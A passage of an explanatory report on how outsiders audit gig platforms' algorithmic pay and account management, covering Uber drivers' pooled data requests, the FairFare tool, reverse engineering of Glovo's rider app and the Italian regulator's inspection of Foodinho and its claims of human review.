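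Their finding that pay became unpredictable is weaker. They trained statistical models on one year's trips, using over 60 details such as distance and time of day, and tested how well the models predicted pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, while one trained on 2022 trips did far worse than guessing the average for 2023. The researchers concluded that drivers' experience of which trips pay well had lost much of its value. But models trained on 2017 or 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024, long after the change, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Uber had altered the data it supplied for 2022, which might explain the failed prediction just as well.

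### What the drivers' files leave open

The volunteers are a tiny part of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. They joined through an organisation that campaigns and goes to court on drivers' behalf, and the study used only files received from October 2023 onwards, after dynamic pricing had arrived. Drivers whose pay had just fallen had more reason to sign up, so the sample may exaggerate the fall. The take rates are less prone to this bias, because drivers could no longer see the fares and so had less chance to sign up because of them. The sample was also young, with about 58% under 40, compared with 32% in official figures for private-hire drivers in London, although a 2019 study using Uber's own records had put the figure for its drivers at 52%.

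The files also lack usable fare data for the year immediately before dynamic pricing began, so the study has no take rates for that period. The gap started in February 2022, when the "original fare" field stopped matching what passengers paid and the commission charges disappeared from the payments table. Uber was changing its terms at the time, partly to comply with the Supreme Court's ruling. A regulator could order Uber to supply the missing fares, but researchers who rely on access requests have to work with whatever the company exports.

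The study has no control group either. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were all changing in the same period, and Binns and colleagues accept that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. The rollout lasted until about summer 2023, so cities that switched later might have provided a comparison, but Uber has not published the dates, and most of the drivers worked in London. The evidence about take rates is stronger, because they could not vary from trip to trip until Uber dropped its fixed commission.

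Uber replied that it did "not recognise the figures" and that some claims were "totally false", according to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It pointed out that drivers see what they will earn from a trip before they accept it and get a weekly breakdown of earnings, and maintained that the percentage it keeps, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years. The unchanged mean supports Uber here, although the two sides use different formulas. Uber deducts passengers' discounts and third-party fees from its share, while the researchers counted the full fare. On a £20 fare with £14 for the driver and a £2 discount, Uber's share is £6 by the researchers' method and £4 by the company's. The BBC quoted no hourly pay figure from Uber, so the reply does not establish whether drivers earn less.

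In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International took the dispute to court in Amsterdam, bringing a collective action on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, as TaxiPoint reports. The organisation argues that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating work make automated decisions in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber has "categorically rejected" the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers in UK* (2026).

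The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research used workers' files for a narrower purpose, to check whether platforms were keeping to parts of their collective agreements. Its study of ride-hailing and food delivery covered agreements in Austria, France and Spain, and workers in every country it studied had trouble exercising their data rights. Binns and colleagues also warn that obtaining the files often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and they advise researchers to find a specialist partner first.

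### Crowdsourced trip records: FairFare

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR's right of access, so researchers there needed another source of data. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built with a drivers' union in Colorado to measure Uber's take rate, the share of each fare the company keeps. The union had first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but drivers would have had to screenshot each offer within 15 to 30 seconds, often while driving. The researchers then suggested putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could report the price they had paid. Drivers rejected this as well, because they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained.

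FairFare relies instead on Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves pay records from gig workers' accounts. Once a driver consents on a website and links their Uber account, Argyle copies the whole trip history and updates it daily. The records include the price the passenger paid. Two team members checked this by taking rides together, one as the driver and the other as the passenger, and comparing the records with what each saw in the app. Lyft's records did not include this price, so FairFare could cover only Uber.

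The union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed 76,625 usable rides from 2017 to 2024. On average, a passenger paid $24.71 and the driver received $13.60 plus a tip of $2.82. FairFare calculates the take rate by dividing the platform's fees by the passenger's price, excluding tips. The average was 30%, which is not directly comparable with the British mean of 25% because Calacci and colleagues removed every ride with a negative take rate. In the earlier example of five fares, leaving out the one on which Uber lost money would raise the mean from 25% to 33%.

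Drivers who answered a survey guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares, but the true figure for them was 33%. They thought 21% would be fair. Uber's share had fallen from a peak of about 44% in 2021–2022 to about 24% in 2024. The researchers could not link these changes to a change in pricing, because Uber does not disclose when each area switched from a fixed commission. Their analysis covers only completed rides, so it does not measure waiting time or show which drivers received which offers.

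The union wanted the data for a campaign. A bill to make ride-hailing companies more transparent had failed in 2023, and some organisers thought legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal figures. FairFare gave the union its own figures for the next round of negotiations. Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75 in June 2024. Since February 2025, companies have had to show drivers, on one screen after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. The law does not limit the take rate, but drivers can now calculate it without FairFare.

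The tool's contribution is uncertain. Calacci and colleagues could not trace any wording in the law to their data. Their evidence of the tool's influence comes from a 45-minute interview with two of the union's organisers, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the union. The organisers particularly valued examples of rides on which Uber took 80% or more. Such rides prove that the pricing system can produce extreme results, but legislators also need the average to judge how common the problem is.

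Crowdsourcing can grow quickly. By November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the country had donated data on over 800,000 rides. But it depends on drivers trusting a private intermediary, Argyle, with access to their accounts, and Uber could restrict what those accounts display.

### Reverse engineering: Glovo's rider app

Access requests and tools like FairFare both use records that a company has chosen to keep and release. A Glovo rider in Italy lost access to their account the day after joining a strike, and the company blamed a technical error. When the rider's lawyer made an access request, the company replied that it had kept only contract and registration data (Priori, 2024, *Reverse engineering per le masse*). Priori's group, Tracking Exposed (later Reversing.works), studied digital platforms and decided to find out what data the app was collecting.

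The investigators could not test the rider's closed account or recreate the strike with another account. A volunteer lent them a working account, and the investigation became a study of privacy. They could no longer explain why the original rider had been shut out.

The researchers installed the app on a clean Android system and left it running for 48 hours without touching it. The app's permissions included access to location, even in the background, but a permission shows only what an app may do. They read its code to see which other companies' software it contained. Next they routed its internet traffic through a program that could decrypt the messages and record where each went. Finally, they used Frida, a tool that inserts code into a running app, to log every time the app requested the phone's location.

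The log showed the app reading the phone's latitude and longitude at 1:58 a.m. on 28 July 2021. That alone does not prove that the position left the phone, but the traffic included messages containing the coordinates to Braze, a company that sends marketing and service messages for its clients. Traffic to mParticle, a company that combines customer data from different sources, was harder to inspect because mParticle's software checked the identity of the server it was connecting to and rejected the researchers' interception program. In September 2022 the researchers used a tool called Frida to disable the check, and found location data in the messages to mParticle too.

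AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that the volunteer was not working a shift during the test and that Glovo's privacy policy named neither company. The researchers repeated the tests in July 2023 with similar results. Foodinho later told inspectors that a software bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking, but a bug confined to that year could not explain the later findings. Agosti, a colleague of Priori's, describes the work in a longer report with Bronowicka and two other co-authors, *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems* (2023).

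Deliveroo's rider app, like Glovo's, sent data to outside companies. A similar test, described in Exodus Privacy's *Focus on Deliveroo Rider app*, found three recipients, including Appboy (now Braze). Some messages contained the rider's courier number. The testers warned that results could vary with the phone and operating system, so such a test needs a record of both and of the app version.

### The "hidden rating"

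The Glovo traffic also contained a field called "rating", with the value 4.5, alongside the rider's name, email address and phone number. Agosti and Priori could not match it to the excellence score or any other score that riders could see, so they called it a "hidden rating". AlgorithmWatch went further and reported that this score was active and rated riders' performance. Glovo declined to comment on it.

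The captured messages could not support that conclusion, because they showed only that the app sent Glovo a field with this name and value. Any calculation of the number, and any use of it to assign orders or shifts, would happen in the back end, which the researchers could not inspect. Testing several accounts would have helped. If riders with very different records had all shown 4.5, the number could hardly have been measuring their work. Even if the value had varied between riders, Glovo might have calculated it without using it. The field was the fixed leftover value that inspectors later traced through the back end.

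Traffic with no suspicious field in it does not prove that there is no secret score, because Glovo could calculate one on its servers and never send it to the phone. The security company mnemonic (2020), which tested a group of apps in a study published by the Norwegian Consumer Council, also found it hard to get a complete picture because of the volume of traffic and the lack of inside knowledge.

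The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Priori estimated that Glovo released a new version of the app about once a week. When Tracking Exposed informally alerted the Garante in 2022, the authority rejected the material as too old to use, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*. The group produced new results in 2023, in a form that the authority could check quickly. The Garante received a report about the app on 7 July that year and sent inspectors to Foodinho's office on 26 July. Reversing.works explains in EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* that the authority's 2024 decision confirmed the off-shift tracking and the undisclosed recipients.

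Few unions could do this work alone. The Digital Freedom Fund, which finances legal cases about digital rights, gave 44,500 euros towards the Glovo case. Reversing.works describes such research as expensive and wants legal protection for the people who do it, since companies may treat reverse engineering as hacking or industrial espionage. Kollnig and Shadbolt argue in *How Decisions by Apple and Google obstruct App Privacy* that choices made by Apple and Google, which make phone operating systems, are also holding back research into what apps do with personal data.

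An outside body can choose between these methods, or combine them, according to what it needs to know.

| Method | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled access requests | How did pay, waiting time and the company's share of fares change for the workers who took part? | What rule produced the results? Are the files complete? Did other workers fare the same? |
| Crowdsourced trip records | How did the company and the driver divide each fare, and how much did this vary? | Who received which offers? What caused a change? |
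| Reverse engineering of the app | What data does the app read and send, when, and to which companies? | What does the back end do with the data? Does it affect anyone's work? |

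## Inspecting on site: the Foodinho case step by step

The Garante could order Foodinho to give it access to Glovo's back end, which riders and researchers could not see. Its inspectors visited Foodinho's registered office in Milan three times between December 2022 and July 2023. In its decision of November 2024, the Garante describes in unusual detail what the inspectors asked, what staff showed them and how the company's answers changed.

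### The message that started the case

Sebastian Galassi, a Glovo rider, died after a road accident during a delivery in Florence on 1 October 2022. Two days later, Glovo sent a message to his account announcing that it had been deactivated for breaching the platform's terms and conditions. His family made the message public. The Garante opened a case on its own initiative and delegated the inspections to the privacy and technological fraud unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police.

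The inspectors reconstructed how the message came to be sent. Foodinho's head of external relations received a news agency's report of the accident at 17:57 on 2 October. At 9:01 the next morning, a manager told an employee to do "as for the others" and set the account to "disabled" with a note. The system required the employee to pick a reason from a list that did not include death, so the employee picked "other". The software then sent its standard message, as it did whenever an account's status changed. The employee told the inspectors that the Spanish parent company controlled the automatic emails and that local staff did not know how they worked.

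Foodinho attributed the message to human error. The Garante disagreed, because the employee had used the system normally and the software would have sent the same text whatever the reason for the change. The manager's phrase also suggested that Foodinho had handled earlier cases the same way.

Because of this, an inquiry that began with one message led to a finding about every rider. The standard text presented a deactivation as final and mentioned no way to contest it, although Foodinho sometimes reopened accounts. The company objected that it had signed up 120,857 riders since 2016 and could not avoid standard messages. The Garante accepted standard messages but wanted different ones for different situations. Foodinho also argued that the GDPR does not protect the dead. This helped little, because Italian law preserves some data rights after death and the case by then also concerned living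 riders.

### How the inspectors worked

Foodinho's staff could postpone questions they could not answer on the spot, but the company then had to reply in writing. The evidence from each visit therefore consisted of an official record of what happened in the office and a later letter with documents attached.

| Visit | Main steps | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| 13–14 December 2022 | Inspectors watched the head of operations open the live map and Galassi's account | 27 December 2022 |
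| 28 February–1 March 2023 | Staff counted deactivations and blocks, explained the excellence score and handed over data files | 16 and 17 March 2023 |
| 26–27 July 2023 | Inspectors checked the privacy notices, searched the databases, exported a table and called the back end directly | 15 September 2023 |

On the first visit the inspectors asked the head of operations to log in and use the live system while they recorded what appeared. This is a good way to start because the inspectors do not need to know the software and the company cannot prepare a cleaned-up version. The live map covered every city in the world where Glovo operated. Clicking a rider's icon brought up an ID number, phone number, vehicle and working slot, and a second click opened the rider's documents and delivery history. The platform still held the files of riders whose accounts Foodinho had closed as far back as 2016.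 Since October 2018 it had also stored the full route of every delivery.

Foodinho later argued in its defence that the platform did not let its staff see riders in other countries, but the inspectors had already recorded a member of staff doing so.

A demonstration like this shows only what one employee's login can do, so the inspectors asked how many other people had the same access. The figures they received in two letters added up to 321 people. Only 65 of them worked for Foodinho, and the rest worked for two call-centre contractors.

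On the second visit, an operations analyst searched the database and counted the deactivations and blocks for 2022. The inspectors also collected data files and the text of a database query that the company had used. An inspector needs the query as well as its result, because a filter can remove relevant cases without the result showing it. One such filter later weakened the expert report that Foodinho used to try to prove that humans made its decisions.

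Repeated visits let the Garante compare Foodinho's answers over time. In December 2022 the company said that it had stopped using facial recognition to check riders' identities that July. In a letter of March 2023 it explained that faults in the app had registered as failed checks and could have blocked riders unjustifiably. By then it was testing the system again, on 3.28% of active riders in early February and 32.61% by mid-March. In September it reported that the system was back in use throughout the country. The Garante concluded that the scans were not indispensable, because Foodinho had been able to deliver food for more than seven months without them.

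Written answers have another advantage in Italy, where the law punishes false statements to the Garante. But they can also overwhelm an authority with material to read. Foodinho submitted some documents in English without a translation, and the Garante complained of "unjustified narrative prolixity" in the company's submissions.

### The "rating" question

In July 2023 the inspectors asked about "rating", the field that Agosti and Priori had found in the app's traffic. They traced it through the system as follows.

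1. Foodinho said that it did not know what the field meant.
2. The inspectors examined the data passing between the app and the back end. They found both an excellence score and a rating, so the two were separate fields.
3. They opened the databases and looked at the table of riders and the table of excellence scores. The company now described the rating as a variable that the excellence score used.
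4. They opened another table, called "courier_rating". It contained ratings that the system had calculated from customers' feedback. The inspectors filtered it for riders working in Italy and exported the result.
5. Foodinho then distinguished two ratings. The one in the table ran from 0 to 1 and belonged to a "flex" model used in other countries, where riders go online without booking a slot. The system calculated it for Italian riders anyway. The one in the app was the leftover value, fixed at 4.5 and out of use since 2021.
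6. Using the login of an operations employee, the inspectors sent a request straight to the back end. It returned a rating of 4.5.

The last two steps explain the number on the rider's phone. A value of 4.5 cannot come from a scale that stops at 1, so the app was not displaying or passing on the calculated rating under the same name. The inspectors also had a reply from the server, which is better evidence than a manager's recollection or a screenshot. The Garante does not state how many accounts they checked this way.

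Agosti and Priori were right that Glovo kept a rating separate from the excellence score, but AlgorithmWatch wrongly reported that the number they had found was an active measure of performance. The inspection also found something close to what the researchers had suspected. Foodinho's systems contained an individual rating for each Italian rider, calculated from customers' feedback, in a table that nobody could have seen from a phone.

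The evidence that the calculated rating never affected anyone is much weaker than the evidence that the app's value was fixed. The Garante accepted that Foodinho did not use the calculated rating in Italy, but its decision mentions no search of the code or the system's logs for programs that read the table. The decision also does not resolve the company's earlier answer that the excellence score used the rating. That answer may have been simple confusion, because the excellence score has its own component based on customer ratings.

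Foodinho argued that the 4.5 was a meaningless number and therefore harmless. The Garante still found a breach, because the company had attached an invented value to each rider and the system was processing ratings that the Italian business did not need. Foodinho removed the fixed value in January 2024. It had learned of the rating only because inspectors asked about it, and the Garante treated this ignorance as serious negligence.

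### Where the records contradicted the company

The rating turned out to be less worrying than it looked, but the reasons for blocking accounts were more worrying. Foodinho wrongly stated in March 2023 that it did not use two of the listed reasons, "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments", in Italy. A file that Foodinho itself had handed over contained the reasons its operators had entered when they disconnected riders, and these included both bad ratings and reassignments. The Garante does not give the number of cases, so it is unclear how often this happened.

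An order is reassigned when a rider turns it down or gives it up after accepting it. Italian law forbids platforms from excluding riders or offering them less work because they refuse a job. Foodinho had assured the inspectors that it never closed accounts for refusals and that reassigning an order did not affect a rider's chances of getting others.

Foodinho's own training slides undermined the second assurance. They told staff that the company could remove a slot's "guaranteed" status if the rider reassigned a single order in a neighbouring slot. At the time it did so only in slots where the rider had reassigned every order, though the rule could vary by city. The Garante understood losing this status to mean losing the booking. Glovo's website also warned riders that frequent reassignments could reduce their earnings, because the algorithm might take time to find them another order. The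 slides and the web page are more persuasive than the assurances in Foodinho's letters because the company prepared them for staff and riders, not for an inspector.

The same file of disconnections showed that call-centre operators had deactivated riders' accounts in many cases. Foodinho had told the inspectors that outside call centres only helped riders sign up and answered their questions during deliveries. It could not show that it had given the operators instructions for deactivating accounts.

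After three visits the Garante still could not list all the reasons a rider might lose access to work. Foodinho had supplied what it called a complete overview, then a second list that did not match it, and the live system contained further reasons. In July 2023 the inspectors learned of four more situations in which the software automatically removed a rider from a slot: missing the check-in, leaving the delivery area, switching off location and losing the connection. The company had described these to the court in Palermo a month earlier. When a company is also in litigation, inspectors should read the court papers, since it may have disclosed more there.

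### Location data outside working hours

Foodinho's answers about location were inconsistent within a single visit. Staff told the inspectors in July 2023 that the company tracked Italian riders only when they were registered for a slot. They then acknowledged that Google Maps, built into the app, collected a rider's position on its own schedule even outside a slot. Foodinho's systems received this location data, but the company said it did not use it.

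The inspectors also examined the back end to see what the app sent to three outside companies: Braze, mParticle and Google's Firebase, a service that helps developers find faults in apps. They found riders' ID numbers, email addresses, phone numbers and device details, but no location data. If the inquiry had ended there, the Garante might have concluded that Agosti and Priori were wrong about location as well.

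Staff mentioned that the app contained software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code from other companies that can collect data on the phone without Foodinho deliberately sending any, so the inspectors asked for details. In its letter of 15 September, Foodinho reported that mParticle received each rider's last known position. While preparing the answer, it had also discovered that a setting for sending precise positions to Braze had been switched on permanently, and it corrected this on 22 August. Its engineers also found old code that might still have been sending riders' ID numbers to Google.

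The back end therefore also gave an incomplete picture, because it showed what Foodinho meant to send but not everything the SDKs collected. The inspectors' findings and the researchers' were reconciled only when a written question obliged the company to examine its own app.

The Garante concluded that the app had sent riders' locations to Google Maps and Braze while they were off work and unaware of it. Until 22 August 2023 this happened even when the app was not open. Foodinho called these technical errors, said it had acted in good faith and argued that it had merely made data available to its suppliers. In January 2024 it also promised regular technical audits, but its next submission, six weeks later, did not mention them. The Garante seems right to hold Foodinho responsible, because a company that puts somebody else's code in an app its workers must use has to find out what that code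 does, and riders cannot do this themselves.

### Conflicting privacy notices

Foodinho's privacy notices should have made much of this unnecessary. On 26 July 2023 the inspectors tried to find the notice as a rider would. The link under the login form on the riders' website did not work. A link at the foot of the page led to a 2019 version that was not available in Italian. The terms and conditions linked to a third page, with a notice from December 2022. The privacy link in the app did not work either.

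Foodinho first suggested that a link was broken, then explained the next day that somebody had made a mistake while moving the website to a new content system. The page had been missing for a week, since 20 July, but the content of the notices was a much bigger problem. Several versions told riders that Foodinho did not create profiles or make automated decisions, while its software was scoring them and blocking their accounts. Foodinho also wrote that it tracked riders only during deliveries. The terms and conditions reserved a right to close an account "for any reason or no reason", but staff described a procedure with defined grounds and a chance to reply.

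One passage made each rider a "data processor" for customers' information, a legal role normally held by a company's suppliers. Riders were supposed to keep a written register of data processing and help Foodinho assess its privacy risks. Foodinho admitted an appendix was wrong and replaced it, but the Garante found the same instructions in the new one.

The company defended its use of many documents as a "layered" approach, in which a short notice leads readers to more detailed ones. Regulators recommend this approach, but it works only if the documents agree and refer to each other. The rider's notice did not refer to the terms that supposedly completed it.

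### Who is responsible for the parent company's software

Foodinho's main procedural objection was that the platform belonged to its Spanish parent, GlovoApp23, so inspectors had come to the wrong company in the wrong country. Under the GDPR, one national authority normally leads when a company's use of data crosses borders within the EU. For a company based in Spain, that would be the Spanish authority, the AEPD.

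The GDPR treats data use as cross-border if a company uses the data in the activities of establishments in more than one member state, or if it uses the data in the activities of a single establishment but substantially affects people in more than one member state. The Garante held that neither condition applied. Foodinho was a separate legal entity, not a branch of GlovoApp23. It signed the contracts with Italian riders, and the inspection concerned only their data.

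Most of the evidence came from the group's own documents. In a franchise agreement of October 2019, Foodinho accepted the role of "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The agreement made GlovoApp23 a "processor" acting on Foodinho's behalf. Foodinho's privacy notice and its December 2022 letter to the inspectors described its role in the same way. A year later, facing a list of alleged violations, the company argued the reverse.

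The Garante was more cautious in its first case against Foodinho, when it saw signs of cross-border data use and informed the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, the AEPD agreed in November 2019 that Italy was competent because the activities substantially affected only riders who worked in Italy. In the second case the Garante saw no need for that procedure. Italy's highest court had meanwhile accepted, in its September 2023 ruling on the first order, that a national company's use of data can be distinct from its parent's even when both rely on the same platform.

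The reasoning is sound on these facts, but it depends on how the group had divided the roles in its contracts and in practice. A parent that contracted with riders directly, or openly took the decisions about their data, would have a better claim to deal with its home authority. Because of the objection, the Garante also never learned how many people across the group could view riders in other countries. Foodinho declined to answer, saying the question was outside the Garante's competence. The Garante replied that protecting Italian riders' data from access abroad was Foodinho's job.

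Foodinho's legal responsibility did not give it control over the software. It had to ask GlovoApp23 to remove the two disputed reasons for blocking accounts, which remained in the system until 29 February 2024, almost a year after Foodinho first mentioned the request.

### The double jeopardy defence

Foodinho also called the case a "photocopy" of the one that began with the July 2019 inspection. It argued that the Garante could not punish it twice for the same conduct and should at least wait until the courts had finished with the first order.

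The Garante replied that the rule against double punishment applies only if both cases concern the same party and the same facts, and one of them has ended in a final penalty. Foodinho was the party in both cases, and the first order became final during the proceedings, but the facts were different. The earlier order covered Foodinho's use of data up to July 2019, and since then the riders, the privacy notices and parts of the software had changed. Foodinho was not yet using facial recognition in 2019, and the first case had not examined account closures or the data sent to Braze and mParticle.

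Foodinho had weakened its own position by attaching a table that compared the two sets of allegations. The company noted there that several allegations were new and that the second inspection had arisen from Galassi's death.

The two cases partly overlapped, since both dealt with the excellence score and automated decisions. But Foodinho had continued to use such a system after the first inspection, and continuing a practice is new conduct. If the company's argument had succeeded, a first penalty would have protected it from later inspections of similar practices. The Garante instead treated the 2021 order as a reason for a heavier penalty.

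### What remained unexamined

The inspectors looked at screens, databases, documents and responses from the back end. The Garante's decision does not describe any examination of the source code. Inspectors could establish several findings without the code, including that the software sent a dead man a message accusing him of breaking the rules, and that operators closed accounts for reasons the company said it did not use.

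The Garante, however, knew the algorithm that assigns orders only from Foodinho's descriptions, which varied. In December 2022 the company listed five factors, related to position, distances, vehicle and phone battery. In July 2023 it also mentioned the cash a rider was carrying and other orders from the same shop. The Garante relied on the list of five in its reasoning and did not comment on the difference. Either list showed that software assigned the orders, which was the legal point, but not how much each factor counted or whether the algorithm considered anything else.

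A controlled test could have answered part of this. On a copy of the system, inspectors could have created two riders in the same place with the same vehicle, given one a history of refused orders and seen who received the next job. They could then have changed only the battery level or the cash. Foodinho also stored riders' past orders, including those they had refused or reassigned, so an analyst could have looked for longer waits after a refusal. This would have been less conclusive than a test, because refusals may be more common at quiet times, but it would have helped check the website's warning about reassignments. The decision does not mention a controlled test or an analysis of past orders.

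The excellence score would have been easier to verify. The inspectors saw the table of scores and obtained the components and the Florence weights, which applied to Galassi's account. They could have recalculated a sample of scores from the underlying records and compared them with the table. The Garante does not report doing so, and its description of the formula relies on the company's explanation. It also reports no interviews with riders and no visit to the Spanish company whose engineers could have explained the software at first hand.

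A court is unlikely to fill these gaps. Foodinho told the Garante that it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay a reduced fine, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Italian law lets a company settle such a case by paying half the fine within the appeal period, which was 30 days for a company based in Italy.

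## Testing the claim that a human decides

Foodinho's main answer to the charge that software managed its riders was that people made the important decisions. To support this, it gave the Garante an expert report on its deactivation procedure in December 2022 and cited the report again in its defence a year later. The inspectors had collected data behind the report and a query used to select the cases, so the Garante could check how the experts had reached their conclusions.

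### Why companies point to a person

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made by software alone. If a person takes the decision, the company does not have to meet the article's conditions, and the worker loses the safeguards it provides. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if no worker has complained or invoked it.

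Foodinho used the claim to resist other duties too. It described its notice under Italy's transparency law as covering "partially automated" processes. It also argued that its excellence score and deactivations did not need a data protection impact assessment, the written study of risks that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of data. The Garante rejected that argument partly because the duty also depends on other features of the system, such as location tracking and the weak position of workers. Scoring riders is profiling even if a person later acts on the score.

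Foodinho also argued that even if its score did produce automated decisions, Article 22 permitted them because they were necessary for its contracts with riders. The Garante replied that it had never disputed this. It objected that Foodinho had not provided the safeguards that the article requires for such decisions.

What human involvement proves depends on when it happens. A Foodinho employee who reopens a blocked account did not decide to block it, and by then the rider may have lost work. Article 22 requires the chance of human intervention because a decision was automated, so a later review cannot show that a human took the original decision. The Palermo court that ordered Foodinho to inform unions in 2023 reasoned similarly about earlier steps. In its view, the company had not proved any human involvement, and the involvement it alleged would at most have concerned entering data or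 starting the system, with the software still producing the final decision.

The Platform Work Directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Platforms now cite human involvement to argue that a rule does not apply to them, but under the Directive they will have to prove it to show that they comply. In both cases, inspectors will need to test whether a human made the decision.

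### What counts as meaningful review

The usual standard comes from guidelines that a working party of EU data protection authorities adopted in February 2018. As the Garante quotes them, a review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, companies should also record in the impact assessment how far people take part in a decision and at what stage.

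An inspector can begin with that record, because a company that relies on human review should already have written it. At the time of the inspections, Foodinho had assessed only its facial recognition. In February 2024 it assessed the excellence score and location tracking, but not blocks, disconnections or order assignment.

The guidelines do not settle what happens when a reviewer has the power to disagree but almost never uses it. The CJEU came close to that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German credit case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

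The Wiesbaden court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the judges noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

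The Garante relied on this judgment in the Foodinho case, citing the court's broad reading of "decision" and its warning that a narrow reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. The parallel is imperfect because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, whereas a platform usually employs or hires the person who reviews its software's output, so it has all the information needed for an explanation. But the court's point about reliance applies equally within one company. If staff close nearly every account that a fraud system flags, the system may in effect be making the decision.

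A reviewer's decisions can match a score in "almost all cases" without the reviewer relying heavily on it, so the rate of agreement is not enough to measure reliance. A lender that rejects 98 of 100 low scorers may be following the score, or it may have rejected the same 98 after looking at their income and debts. To tell which, an inspector needs to know what reviewers looked at and what they would have decided without the score.

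### The query that could find only people

Foodinho's experts examined the records of deactivated accounts and concluded that human operators had intervened. The Garante found that the query used to select those records returned only deactivations linked to an operator whose email address had a particular format. If the software had closed an account by itself, the record would have had no such address, so the experts would never have seen it.

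Suppose a company closes 100 accounts, 60 through operators and 40 automatically. The query returns only the 60 records with an operator. If operators had closed only five accounts, it would return five. The result is 100% human in both cases, so it doesn't show what proportion of all closures were manual. The name of the query file included the words "manual deactivations", and the query may have worked well as a way of listing those. To find out what proportion of deactivations were manual, the experts needed to retrieve every deactivation and sort them by who or what had carried them out.

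Even a complete list would not have established that the person who changed a rider's status had read the rider's defence or could have refused. An operator's address in a record is evidence only that somebody used that account to make the change. The employee who disabled Sebastian Galassi's account after his death was following a manager's instruction and did not know how the system produced the message that followed.

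The Garante showed that the expert report could not prove Foodinho's claim. But it does not report running the corrected query itself, and it did not establish how many riders the software had deactivated on its own. With access to the database, the inspectors could probably have obtained that number.

### What the counts can prove

The experts also noted that there were few enough deactivations for people to have handled them, and took this as confirmation that people had done so. The Garante compared the experts' count with figures from its own inspection.

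| Count | Daily average | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,768 deactivations, 1 March to 20 December 2022 (expert report) | 3,768 ÷ 295 = 12.8 | Staff could have handled this many cases | Whether they did, and how carefully |
| 6,369 deactivations, all of 2022 (inspection) | 6,369 ÷ 365 = 17.4 | The experts' figure understated the average workload | Who or what closed the accounts |
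| 53,861 blocks, all of 2022 (inspection) | 53,861 ÷ 365 = 147.6 | Staff may have had far more cases to deal with | How much staff time each block took |
| 198 manual changes to scores and shifts in seven days (expert report) | 198 ÷ 7 = 28.3 | Staff could change some results by hand | Whether anyone reviewed the results they left alone |

The inspectors' daily average for deactivations is about 37% higher than the experts'. The periods differ, which could account for some of the gap. To account for all of it, Foodinho would have had to deactivate 2,601 accounts in the 70 days of 2022 that the experts did not cover (January, February and late December). That is 37 a day, almost three times the rate the experts reported for the rest of the year. Otherwise, the experts' count missed some cases within their own period, and the email filter is a likely cause. A count without the filter for 1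 March to 20 December would settle which explanation is right.

Foodinho replied that a higher number of deactivations did not weaken the experts' conclusion and even confirmed the value of human intervention. The Garante answered that the experts had inferred human involvement from a light workload, so a heavier one undermined the inference. That objection is valid, but 17 deactivations a day is still manageable. One person working eight hours every day would have 27 minutes for each, compared with 38 minutes on the experts' figure.

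Adding the blocks makes a bigger difference, giving 165 cases a day, or just under three minutes each for the same person. But the software imposed the blocks, and staff became involved only when a rider asked to return, so some cases may have needed no staff time. Foodinho could also have had ten people doing the work. The Garante's decision does not give the number of reviewers, so nobody can calculate the time available per case.

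A more basic weakness of the experts' approach is that a low workload shows only that human review was possible. A company with very few deactivations could still automate all of them.

### Peaks and manual changes

The expert report also examined how quickly the documents of people signing up as riders were approved, and found the average rate compatible with human work. The Garante looked at the detailed data and found peaks well above the rate the experts considered possible for a person.

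An average can hide this. An employee who approves 240 documents in an eight-hour day averages two minutes on each, but if 180 of those approvals fall within one hour, the employee averaged 20 seconds on each during that hour. The Garante does not publish the size of the peaks or say whether several employees were working at once. A batch of approvals could also mean that the system saved earlier work late. Approval times for each reviewer would distinguish between these explanations. Foodinho's experts had set the limit and their own data exceeded it, so the company needed to explain why.

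The 198 manual changes concerned the excellence score and the delivery slots. Foodinho called them "significant" supervision, pointing in particular to staff raising the number of riders a slot could take. The Garante objected that the experts had studied changes to the score and not how riders originally got it. It also thought 198 changes in a week were far too few for a workforce of thousands.

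The first objection is stronger, because when an employee adds places to a Saturday dinner slot, more riders can work but those with high scores still choose first. The small number is weaker evidence, because a reviewer who agrees with a score leaves it unchanged. Staff could in theory have reviewed every score. If 10,000 riders were using the calendar and a reviewer spent one minute on each rider before each of the two weekly openings, the reviews would take 333 hours a week, which is work for roughly eight full-time employees. Such a team would leave rotas, logins and notes that an inspector could ask to see.

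### Deactivations with little left to decide

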